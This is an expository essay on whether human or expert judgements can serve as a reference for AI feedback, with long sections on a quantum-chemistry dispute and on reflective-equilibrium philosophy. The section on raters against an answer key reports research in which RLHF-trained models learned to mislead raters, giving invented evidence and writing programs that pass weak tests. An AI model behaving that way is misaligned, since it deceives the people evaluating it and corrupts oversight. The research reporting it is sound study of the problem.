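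The 77% is an estimate of human performance, and a model could exceed it. Each label comes from a confident researcher after discussion, while the scores used to check it come from researchers who may have been unsure. Baig and colleagues also drew the two proposals' scores separately, because for many pairs no single researcher outside the discussion had judged both. Agreement was 83% where one had, but that was only 50 of the 92 pairs. The pairs are also much clearer than a typical choice between proposals, because the filters removed most of the close choices.

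Before the filter for score gaps is applied, agreement rises from 53% to 68%, which Baig and colleagues attribute to discussion and confidence combined. The evidence for discussion alone is weak. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be due to chance, since there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

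The recorded discussions are more informative about why experts disagree. A language model sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
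| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and gaps in knowledge fit the model behind the noise ceiling, in which people miss an answer they would otherwise give. That model does not cover different weights, because two careful researchers could still weigh things differently after resolving every factual question. The differing expectations are partly errors too, but nobody can tell who is wrong until someone tries the technique.

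At least one of Fable 5's errors had an identifiable cause. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it judged only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs correctly. The researchers' instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models given the same instructions still focused on it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

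### Raters against an answer key

For some tasks, developers can check raters against known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They measured raters' errors before and after training a model on human approval, or an imitation of it. The models were small and are now long out of date.

In the question-answering task, 35 people saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

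Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from judgements on this task and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

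| Training | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that was correct hardly changed. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. The raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' tests.

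The programming results also show how much raters' errors overlap. Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63, but a rater's verdict correlated with the answer key at only 0.49. If raters erred independently, the correlation between two of them would be the product of their correlations with the key, or 0.49² = 0.24. The observed 0.63 is much higher, so raters often made the same mistakes, as one would expect when everyone relies on a few simple tests. A noise ceiling calculated from the correlation between raters would have made them look far more accurate than they were.

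Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the conclusion about training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models saw no story at all, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue plausibly but not to answer correctly. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper does not mention the restriction.

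They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the shortened stories held back learning, but they don't explain all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific or programming experiments, although they found that the code had also truncated about 30% of the programming problems.

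They also did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' error rates remain valid measurements of how often people misjudged those particular outputs, but the criticism makes it much less certain that ordinary training would produce outputs as misleading. People given three minutes were wrong on more than 40% of questions even before the reinforcement learning, so its faults cannot explain that figure.

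### What an answer key can measure

An answer key is also a reference level with its own errors. Three to five people without a time limit determined the right answers to the questions about the passages, so the experiment largely compared hurried readers with unhurried ones. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average, but it could still fail on some other input. Both keys are still much closer to the truth than the judgements of a rater under time pressure.

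Such tests measure errors about facts and correctness. A rater who overlooked a sentence in the passage will usually accept the correction on seeing it, but no answer key can show that a rater is wrong to prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. Questions with answer keys are also mostly ones on which careful people agree, so error rates measured on them could be too high or too low for questions of value.

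*IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of reward models for video, shows how much the two kinds of judgement can differ. When its designers altered how a video was made, for instance by using a weaker generator, people picked the expected video in 84–100% of cases, depending on the alteration, and did better than the best of nine reward models on every alteration. When people compared videos from three trained generators, with no built-in answer, they agreed only 59.4% of the time. Each pass through the 240 comparisons gave a consistent ranking of the generators, but the ranking changed between passes. Carelessness would have made the rankings inconsistent within a pass, so the raters were more likely applying different standards.

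The remaining link is between informed judgement and considered values. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the error of a reward as Δ = r* − r̃, where r̃ is the reward used in training and r* is what developers actually want. They describe r* as unobserved, so Δ cannot be calculated. Expert judgements are not an obvious substitute for r*. Baig and colleagues' study scheduled about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. None of these studies measured how far the choices of raters or experts were from their own considered values.

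## Two trusted quantum methods that disagree

When experts disagree about an answer, a developer may have no better judge to ask. Chemists have the same problem with some large molecules. CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC) are the two most trusted methods for computing how strongly molecules attract each other. They usually agree for small molecules, but for some large ones they differ by several times chemical accuracy, and experiments are too imprecise to show which is closer to the true value.

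### The size of the gap

The disputed quantity is the *interaction energy* of molecules that hold together without forming a chemical bond:

E_int = E(complex) − E(molecule 1) − E(molecule 2).

A more negative value means stronger binding. Tiny relative errors in the three totals matter because the interaction energy can be as small as one ten-thousandth of the total.

In *Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods*, Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2021) computed it with both methods for 17 complexes. The table shows five of them, with energies in kcal/mol.

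| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | DMC | Gap outside the error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two benzene molecules, stacked | 24 | −2.67 ± 0.07 | −2.38 ± 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Two octadecane chains | 112 | −11.0 ± 0.2 | −11.4 ± 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Two coronene molecules, stacked | 72 | −20.6 ± 0.6 | −18.1 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A larger carbon sheet and a DNA base pair | 101 | −28.7 ± 1.0 | −24.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 |
| A buckyball inside a carbon ring | 132 | −41.7 ± 1.7 | −31.1 ± 1.4 | 7.6 |

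The DMC error bars are 95% confidence intervals for the sampling noise. The CCSD(T) error bars are estimates of the error from the finite basis set and from a *local approximation*, which saves computing time by treating distant electrons less exactly. For the last column, Al-Hamdani and colleagues moved each value toward the other by its full error bar. For the buckyball, a ball of 60 carbon atoms, the gap only shrank from 10.6 to 7.6 kcal/mol.

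The methods agree on the octadecane pair, which has more atoms than the coronene pair, so size alone does not explain the gap. Coronene is a flat molecule of seven fused rings whose electrons shift easily, and the worst disagreements all involve molecules of this type. The gap is 11% of the CCSD(T) value for the benzene pair, 12% for the coronene pair and 25% for the buckyball. The disagreement may therefore already exist in small molecules, where the error bars make it hard to detect.

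The choice of reference also affects how chemists judge the level below. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tested two versions of DFT that differ in how they model weak attractions. One closely matched CCSD(T) and the other DMC, so a chemist with only one of these references would have judged a different version better depending on which reference it was.

Measurements have not settled the matter because they rarely capture the computed quantity alone. The calculations describe two rigid molecules in empty space at absolute zero. Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* that experimental results include the effects of temperature and solvent, and that removing these effects introduces errors that are hard to quantify. For similar large complexes, Al-Hamdani and colleagues mention uncertainties of up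 to a few kcal/mol in the energies that chemists derive from experiments.

Crystals offer a cleaner test, but even there the measurements are too uncertain to show which method is more accurate. *Efficient first-principles modeling of complex molecular crystals at sub-chemical accuracy* (Shi, Herman and colleagues, 2026) compared computed and measured energies for 23 crystals of small organic molecules. CCSD(T) and DMC each differed from experiment by 3.4 kJ/mol (0.8 kcal/mol) on average, and from each other by 3.1 kJ/mol. The experimental uncertainty was more than 4 kJ/mol for 21 of the 23 crystals.

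### The main approximation in each method

More computing time can reduce some errors in both methods, such as sampling noise or the error from a finite basis set. Each method also relies on an approximation that more computing time does not improve unless someone changes the method. CCSD(T) approximates the effect of three electrons moving together, which is the "(T)" in its name, and DMC approximates where the wavefunction changes sign.

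DMC starts from a trial wavefunction Ψ_T and computes

Ψ = exp[−τ(H − E_T)] Ψ_T

for larger and larger τ, where E_T is an adjustable energy. The trial wavefunction is a mixture of the molecule's exact states, and the exponential multiplies the state with energy E_n by exp[−τ(E_n − E_T)]. States with higher energies therefore fade relative to the ground state, until only the ground state is left. In practice, a program follows a population of *walkers*, each of which is a complete list of electron positions. The walkers move at random, multiply where the energy is low and disappear where it is high.

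An electronic wavefunction must change sign when two electrons with the same spin swap places, but a population of walkers cannot be negative. Chemists avoid this problem by taking the *nodes*, the places where the wavefunction is zero, from the trial wavefunction and not letting walkers cross them. Exact nodes would give the exact energy, but the nodes usually come from a DFT or Hartree–Fock calculation, and their inaccuracy causes the *fixed-node error*.

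By the variational principle, this error can only raise a total energy, but it can shift an interaction energy either way. The binding looks too weak if the error is larger for the complex than for the separate molecules, and too strong if it is smaller.

### Changing the triples

Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules*, attribute the gap to the "(T)". They first repeated the CCSD(T) calculation for the coronene pair without the local approximation and with a very different kind of basis set. They got −21.1 ± 0.5 kcal/mol, in line with the earlier −20.6, which ruled out the local approximation and the basis set as the cause. The (T) term supplies about −8 kcal/mol of this, so an error of about 40% in it would explain the whole difference from DMC.

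To estimate the triple excitations T₃, one can start from

T₃ ≈ ([V, T₂] + ½[[V, T₂], T₂]) / Δ.

Here V is the repulsion between electrons, T₂ describes the double excitations, Δ is a difference of orbital energies, and [A, B] means AB − BA. CCSD(T) keeps only the first term. The second term has the opposite sign and accounts for *screening*, in which other electrons shift and so weaken the repulsion. This term is small in most small molecules but matters more when electrons shift easily. In a metal, where electrons move freely, leaving it out makes the CCSD(T) energy diverge.

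Schäfer and colleagues used a modified method, CCSD(cT), which keeps both terms. It gave −19.3 ± 0.5 kcal/mol for the coronene pair, which agrees with the DMC value of −18.1 ± 0.8 within the error bars. The buckyball complex was too large for a direct calculation, so they estimated its energy from a trend across smaller complexes and obtained −35.6 ± 2.0. If that estimate is right, the triples explain a little over half of the 10.6 kcal/mol disagreement, and the remaining difference exceeds the error bars by 1.1 kcal/mol.

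The new result's closer agreement with DMC doesn't show that it is more accurate. Schäfer and colleagues therefore compared CCSD(cT) with CCSDT, which includes triple excitations in full. For a set of small complexes, CCSD(cT) closely matched the full triples' contribution to the binding, while CCSD(T) overestimated it.

CCSDT is not exact either, because it leaves out quadruple excitations. CCSD(T) omits them too, but *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (Jiang, Győri and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can be more accurate than CCSDT because of the cancellation between its errors in triples and quadruples. Correcting only the triples could spoil that cancellation. Schäfer and colleagues accept that the cancellation works in very small molecules but argue that it breaks down when CCSD(T) overestimates the triples by 20–30%, as it does for the coronene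 pair.

### Adding the quadruples

Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, tested this argument with CCSDT(Q), which adds an estimate of the quadruples to the full triples. The method takes far too much computing time for the coronene pair, so they used it on smaller stacks of acenes, which are straight rows of fused benzene rings. They found that the binding grows almost linearly with the number of rings. Including the full triples weakened the binding by about 1.05 kJ/mol per ring, and adding the quadruples restored about 0.56.

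They then assumed that the corrections for the coronene pair are related in the same way as those for a stack of two six-ring acenes. They could compute a less demanding correction for both systems, and the two values were almost the same, 1.37 and 1.34 kJ/mol, which makes the assumption plausible. The table gives the resulting estimates, converted to kcal/mol, with the other values for the coronene pair.

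| Method | Treatment of triples and quadruples | Interaction energy |
|---|---|---|
| CCSD | Neither | −13.4 ± 0.5 |
| CCSD(T) | Estimated triples | −20.7 ± 0.2 |
| CCSD(cT) | Estimated triples with screening | −19.3 ± 0.5 |
| CCSDT | Full triples | −18.9 ± 0.4 |
| CCSDT(Q) | Full triples, estimated quadruples | −19.9 ± 0.3 |
| DMC | Does not use excitations | −18.1 ± 0.8 |

Including full triples brings coupled cluster close to DMC, as Schäfer and colleagues found, but adding quadruples reverses about half of that change. By this estimate, CCSD(T) makes the binding about 0.8 kcal/mol too strong. CCSDT(Q) still differs from DMC by another 1.8 kcal/mol, which Fishman and colleagues think is probably fixed-node error. The error bars cover more than half of this remaining difference, so the evidence against DMC here is weaker than it appears from the central values.

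For the buckyball complex, Fishman and colleagues put the error of CCSD(T) at no more than 4.5%, or about 1.9 kcal/mol, far below the 25% gap between CCSD(T) and DMC. This limit comes from their earlier paper, *Another Angle on Benchmarking Noncovalent Interactions* (2024), and depends on extending a trend from smaller stacks. Schäfer and colleagues' estimate, equivalent to a 15% error, also relies on a trend in smaller complexes. Both teams use coupled-cluster theory, so the dispute is also between users of the same method.

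### Improving the nodes

A wider comparison showed that the triples could not be the whole explanation. In *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset*, Shi, Della Pia and colleagues (2025) applied DMC to 66 pairs of medium-sized molecules that already had CCSD(T) values. Some pairs are held together mainly by *dispersion*, an attraction that arises when electron fluctuations in one molecule affect the electrons in the other. DMC gives weaker binding than CCSD(T) for these pairs, as it does for coronene. It gives stronger binding for pairs joined by hydrogen bonds, where the attraction is mostly between opposite charges.

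An overestimate of the triples would make the CCSD(T) binding too strong, so it can't explain the disagreement on the hydrogen-bonded pairs, where CCSD(T) gives the weaker binding. The largest difference was 0.8 kcal/mol, for two molecules of acetic acid. This pair has 64 electrons, compared with 672 in the buckyball complex, so chemists can run much better calculations on it.

Lambie and colleagues relaxed the approximations in both methods for the acetic acid pair. In coupled cluster, they enlarged the basis set, included the innermost electrons and estimated the effect of higher excitations. None of these changes moved the result by much more than 0.1 kcal/mol, and the higher excitations either made almost no difference or widened the gap between the methods. In DMC, they checked the effects of the time step and the simplified treatment of inner electrons, and both made little difference.

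They then improved the nodes with *backflow*, which lets each electron's effective position depend on where all the others are. The DMC value moved from −20.13 ± 0.06 to −19.65 ± 0.14 kcal/mol, which agrees with the best comparable coupled-cluster value of −19.52. A pair made of water and a peptide fragment showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that the nodes caused the disagreement in these two cases. The backflow calculations for the acetic acid pair took 2.9 million processor-core hours, about seven times as many as the standard ones.

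Nakano, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*, tried a less demanding improvement on 12 pairs. Their trial wavefunction describes electrons in pairs, and the program adjusts the weights of the orbitals that make up each pair. In one of the largest cases this took only 2.2 times the usual computing time. Half of the 12 pairs are hydrogen-bonded, and in the other half dispersion plays a large part. These are six of the results, in kcal/mol:

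| Pair | Type | DMC, standard nodes | DMC, improved nodes | CCSD(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid, two molecules | Hydrogen bond | −20.29 | −19.74 | −19.39 |
| Formic acid, two molecules | Hydrogen bond | −19.70 | −19.09 | −18.81 |
| Water and peptide fragment | Hydrogen bond | −8.48 | −7.95 | −8.20 |
| Methylamine, two molecules | Hydrogen bond | −4.17 | −4.07 | −4.20 |
| Benzene, two molecules | Dispersion | −2.40 | −2.33 | −2.70 |
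| Uracil and cyclopentane | Dispersion | −3.72 | −3.7 | −4.07 |

For the hydrogen-bonded pairs, the average difference from CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kcal/mol. For acetic acid, the difference fell because the binding became weaker by about half a kcal/mol. The improved nodes lowered the total energy of the two separate molecules by about 5.5 kcal/mol combined, but lowered that of the pair by only about 5.0.

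The binding energies of the dispersion-bound pairs hardly changed, although the improved nodes lowered their total energies too. This counts against the standard nodes as the cause of the disagreement, but it doesn't rule out fixed-node error. The improved nodes are still approximate, and Nakano and colleagues adjusted only the weights of the orbitals, not the orbitals themselves. If the remaining error affects a complex more than its separate molecules, DMC will still give the wrong binding energy. Lambie and colleagues expected backflow to be crucial for resolving the discrepancies in dispersion-bound complexes too, but did not test it on any.

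### What is settled and what is open

It is now fairly clear that the disagreement does not come from careless calculations. Several groups have obtained CCSD(T) values close to −21 kcal/mol for the coronene pair with different programs and basis sets, and two groups have obtained DMC values of −18.1 and −17.5 kcal/mol. For small hydrogen-bonded pairs, most of the error comes from the standard DMC nodes, and coupled cluster is the better reference.

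Schäfer's and Fishman's groups both find that CCSD(T) binds stacked carbon molecules too strongly. They disagree about how much, and the difference grows with size, from about 1 kcal/mol for the coronene pair to at least 4 for the buckyball complex. Nobody has shown what accounts for the rest of the gap. Nakano and colleagues call the origin of the discrepancy for dispersion-bound pairs an open question, and in November 2026 Jiang and colleagues still described an "ongoing controversy".

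A third method could help if its approximations differed from those of both CCSD(T) and DMC. *Self-Refinement of Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo via Non-Orthogonal Configuration Interaction* (2025) presents auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo as a promising alternative to CCSD(T), but its long computing time still hinders its use on large systems. Schäfer and colleagues also noted that no one had repeated the DMC calculation for the buckyball complex with an independent program. Repeating it would be useful because the largest disagreement depends on that single value.

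### Why chemists can investigate the dispute

CCSD(T) and DMC both approximate the solution of the Schrödinger equation. For fixed positions of the nuclei, that equation has one lowest energy for the complex and one for each molecule, so only one interaction energy is correct. If the two methods give different values, at least one of them is wrong. Rival ways of helping people reach considered values may not share a single correct answer, in which case two different results could both be legitimate.

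Chemists can also change one approximation at a time while still solving the same equation. If a change barely affects the answer, as with the inner electrons in the acetic acid pair, that approximation is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. If the change moves the answer towards the other method's value, as better nodes did, the approximation may be a cause. This isn't proof, however, because a new error could have the same effect.

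DMC provides an independent check on whether a change is an improvement. Better nodes lower the total energy, and the variational principle guarantees that a lower total is closer to the true energy. Nakano and colleagues could therefore show that their nodes were better without assuming that CCSD(T) was right. They also had to check that the improvement was balanced between the complex and its parts, so they moved the two molecules far apart and confirmed that the energy of the pair equalled the sum of their separate energies within the noise.

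Coupled cluster has no such guarantee, so chemists check whether successive corrections shrink. For the coronene pair, going from CCSD(T) to full triples weakens the binding by about 1.8 kcal/mol, and adding quadruples strengthens it by about 1.0 kcal/mol. The next correction is probably smaller, but these figures alone don't prove it.

Small test cases make this practical. The two methods clearly disagree on the acetic acid pair, which is small enough for calculations that would be impossible on the buckyball complex. But they may disagree on a small pair for a different reason than on a large one, as they seem to for the hydrogen-bonded and dispersion-bound pairs.

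### When the two methods agree

Agreement between CCSD(T) and DMC is useful evidence because their main approximations are so different. In *Extending quantum-mechanical benchmark accuracy to biological ligand-pocket interactions*, Puleva, Medrano Sandonas and colleagues treat close agreement between the two methods as a "platinum standard". They compared the methods on 42 pairs of molecules that resemble a drug in a protein pocket. The methods agreed within the estimated uncertainties for 31 pairs, and the average difference was 0.47 kcal/mol.

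Agreement between two DMC calculations with the same kind of nodes is weaker evidence than agreement between DMC and CCSD(T). The two DMC results for the coronene pair agree, which helps check the programs and the sampling, but both would have much the same fixed-node error. CCSD(T) and DMC are less likely to share an error, though they can still agree by accident. DMC gives stronger binding than CCSD(T) for hydrogen-bonded pairs and weaker binding for dispersion-bound pairs. These differences can cancel in a complex with both kinds of attraction, and many of the pairs studied by Puleva and colleagues are of this mixed type.

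The methylamine pair in the table from Nakano and colleagues may be an example of accidental agreement. With standard nodes, DMC gave −4.17 kcal/mol and CCSD(T) gave −4.20, a difference no larger than the sampling noise. With improved nodes, DMC gave −4.07, further from CCSD(T). The shift is only about twice its standard error, so it could be partly noise. If it is real, the original match depended on a fixed-node error that happened to bring DMC closer to CCSD(T).

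## Whether reflection gives human feedback a top reference

When CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo disagree, chemists know that one correct energy exists, because the Schrödinger equation defines it. For considered values to play the same role in human feedback, a person's reflection would have to reach the same values by any sensible route, and the person would need a reason to judge present choices by them. To work like an experiment, considered values would also need to have some effect that a developer could observe.

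Many people want AI systems to meet such a standard. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, asked 150 Americans about AI that steers cars or allocates kidneys. Over a quarter called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called this very desirable. These answers show that the standard appeals to people, but not that each person would reach a definite decision under those conditions.

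### Balancing judgements and principles

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of where moral reflection should end. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from a person's *considered judgements*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people make such judgements when they are reasonably well informed, are not upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. People hold some of these judgements firmly, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, but are much less sure of others, such as how to distribute wealth.

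The person then looks for principles that would account for the judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person may revise either, and keeps adjusting both until they match. Rawls calls the result *reflective equilibrium*. Even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points", and the equilibrium is "not necessarily stable", because a new case or argument may upset it.

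Mikhail (2011) points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" in two ways. In different passages, it helps to justify principles of justice and to describe a particular person's sense of justice. For the descriptive use, Rawls argues that the best description fits the judgements the person holds after weighing rival accounts, rather than the ones held before. This use is closer to what a developer needs. If Rawls is right, a reward model trained on raters' first choices has learned from the wrong data, even if it predicts those choices perfectly.

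Philosophers disagree about how much the first judgements should count. In a *narrow* equilibrium, the person only smooths out irregularities in those judgements. In a *wide* one, which Rawls preferred, the person considers every plausible principle and every relevant argument, and may end up with very different views. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task. Chemists cannot complete full configuration interaction for a large molecule either, but they can list the excitations they have left out, whereas nobody can list the arguments a person has yet to hear.

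Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements they hold with little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that counts against this, in which someone with far-right commitments feels only a faint pull towards equality. That person could then discard a judgement that reflection might have strengthened. Developers who drop raters' slight preferences take a similar risk.

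A greater difficulty for a reference level is that one person may have several equilibria, as Rawls acknowledged. Suppose a rater believes that an assistant should always volunteer the whole truth, but approves of one that did not mention survival rates to a frightened patient who hadn't asked. She can make her views consistent either by adding an exception to her principle or by withdrawing her approval. Her choice may depend on whether she has just read about a patient who was needlessly upset or about one who made a bad decision in ignorance.

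Hartree–Fock calculations have a similar ambiguity. The program adjusts the orbitals until they are consistent with the average repulsion they produce, and different starting guesses can lead to different consistent solutions. The chemist can then use the variational principle to choose the one with the lower energy, but we can't choose between reflective equilibria this way because they have no energy to compare.

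The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that when two people reach different equilibria, they can retrace their steps, find where they diverged, and ask who made the better decision there. This may expose a mistake, but if it doesn't, Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views can be equally justified. He regards this as pluralism, not relativism. On his view, reflective equilibrium can still justify beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee the single answer that a reference level needs.

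A coherent set of views may also be a bad one. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief does not make it credible. Someone who starts with a fixed commitment to killing at random might still hold it at reflective equilibrium, just as a calculation with a poor functional can reach a net force of zero. Defenders answer that wide reflection exposes such a person to every argument against the commitment. That makes the commitment less likely to survive but does not rule it out.

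### Advice from a better-informed self

Other philosophers define what is good for a person as what a better-informed version of that person would want. Brandt himself proposed a test of this kind. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which he described as confronting desires with relevant information (quoted in Murphy, 1999).

Peter Railton's version has an ordinary person, A, and an idealised A+. In the definition that Loeb (1995) quotes, A+ is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and makes no errors of reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The difference matters because A needs many things that A+ does not. For example, an A+ who already knows how a drug works needs no explanation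 of it, but may well want A to get one.

Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that, on this account, values consist of natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If so, A's good is like the exact energy of a very large molecule, which is definite even though nobody can compute it.

Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made their desires as coherent as possible. Smith adds that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. Railton's account doesn't require this convergence,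 so it can give each person a different target.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a target of this kind for a very powerful AI system. He introduces it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The full proposal extends this to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".

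The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips.

Yudkowsky also describes three ways the end point may be unclear. *Spread* means that nobody can predict what the person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He calls these measures ad hoc and gives them no units, but together they resemble an outline of an error budget.

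As spread, muddle and distance grow, the extrapolation should quickly lose its power to make the AI act, and more slowly lose its power to hold the AI back. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes of combining the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", so he does not assume that there is only one equilibrium.

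### Lives that nobody can compare

Rosati (1995) uses the term *Ideal Advisor* accounts for theories like Railton's. She notes that they seem to provide a standard for comparing very different lives, even if people cannot use it when choosing. She and the philosopher David Sobel both argue that the standard fails.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable. To compare lives, an advisor must know what living each one is like, and often can't learn this from a description. But living one life changes what it is like to live another. For example, part of life in a closed religious community is not knowing the alternatives, so an advisor who remembers life in a modern city can't experience the community as its members do.

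The advisor might instead live each life without memories of the others and recover all the memories at the end. But the advisor probably couldn't hold so many lives in mind at once. Each life would also have taught the advisor its own standards, and the theory does not specify which ones to use for the final comparison. If the memories return one at a time, their order may matter too. An advisor who first remembers being a monk may judge a banker's life differently from one who first remembers being the banker.

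These problems matter less for most of what raters judge. An advisor choosing between two answers about a drug needs medical facts and some knowledge of the patient, not experience of whole lives. The problems matter more when the choice is about how to live, such as whether an assistant should encourage a user to leave a religious community.

Rosati also questions the advisor's authority. In Norlin's (1995) summary, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Complete information might change A+'s character as well as his beliefs, and A could then reasonably ask why such a different person's wishes should count. Sobel adds that A+ might see A's limited life much as most people see life with severe brain damage, and might even prefer that A die.

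Rosati thinks the account identifies people with their current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those motivations include personal ideals, so a timid person who admires courage already has a reason to listen to a braver self. This reply works if A already had the ideal, but it is less convincing if A+ acquired the ideal only through information that A lacks.

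Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests a compromise. He thinks that people who help a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". The advisor would then have the most authority when a short explanation would persuade the actual person. Considered values could then only modestly correct present views, but a developer could test these corrections by giving people the explanation.

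### Preferences that the question creates

People may also have no settled preference for reflection to uncover. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Ghafouri and colleagues recount a well-known example in which people choose differently about a medical treatment when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. The two descriptions are arithmetically equivalent, so the effect is harder to excuse than a changed rating for a reworded request. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from such findings that asking for a preference influences how it forms.

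A realist can reply that something can be real even if we measure it badly. Hydrogen had a definite dissociation energy even though Bohr and Langmuir both got it badly wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many ratings reflect real preferences, but they think some do. They expect a genuine preference to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, to predict what the person does, and to fit with their related attitudes. They also accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it.

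However, the 75% depends on the mix of contexts. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers 95% of the time when the instructions stress detail and 55% of the time when they stress brevity. The average is 75% if the two kinds of instructions are equally common, but 59% if nine in ten stress brevity. The strength of this rater's preference therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the mix of instructions, whereas physicists could define the dissociation energy of hydrogen without mentioning any instrument.

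The research that Kanwal and Tran survey is compatible with both views. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. Wants vary with hunger, stress and time pressure. Abstract values are fairly persistent, and people in different cultures organise them similarly, but they do not uniquely determine what people choose. A rater can therefore have stable values but no settled preference between two answers.

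### What happens when people reflect

If inconsistent answers are mostly measurement error, careful reflection should make them more consistent, and different ways of reflecting should lead to similar results. Existing experiments only partly test this.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that guides individual reflection. In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent behaved respectfully while it collected apples near other agents' orchards. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone. Participants first gave their views on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others, and prompted them to respond. Afterwards, the participants in each study all labelled the same set of 50 scenarios.

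Blair and colleagues gave a second language model the whole dialogue and had it predict each person's labels. It was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. Reflection may have helped people form clearer views, or the dialogue may only have given the model more information about views they already had. Participants labelled the 50 scenarios only after the dialogue, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations or show how many judgements changed.

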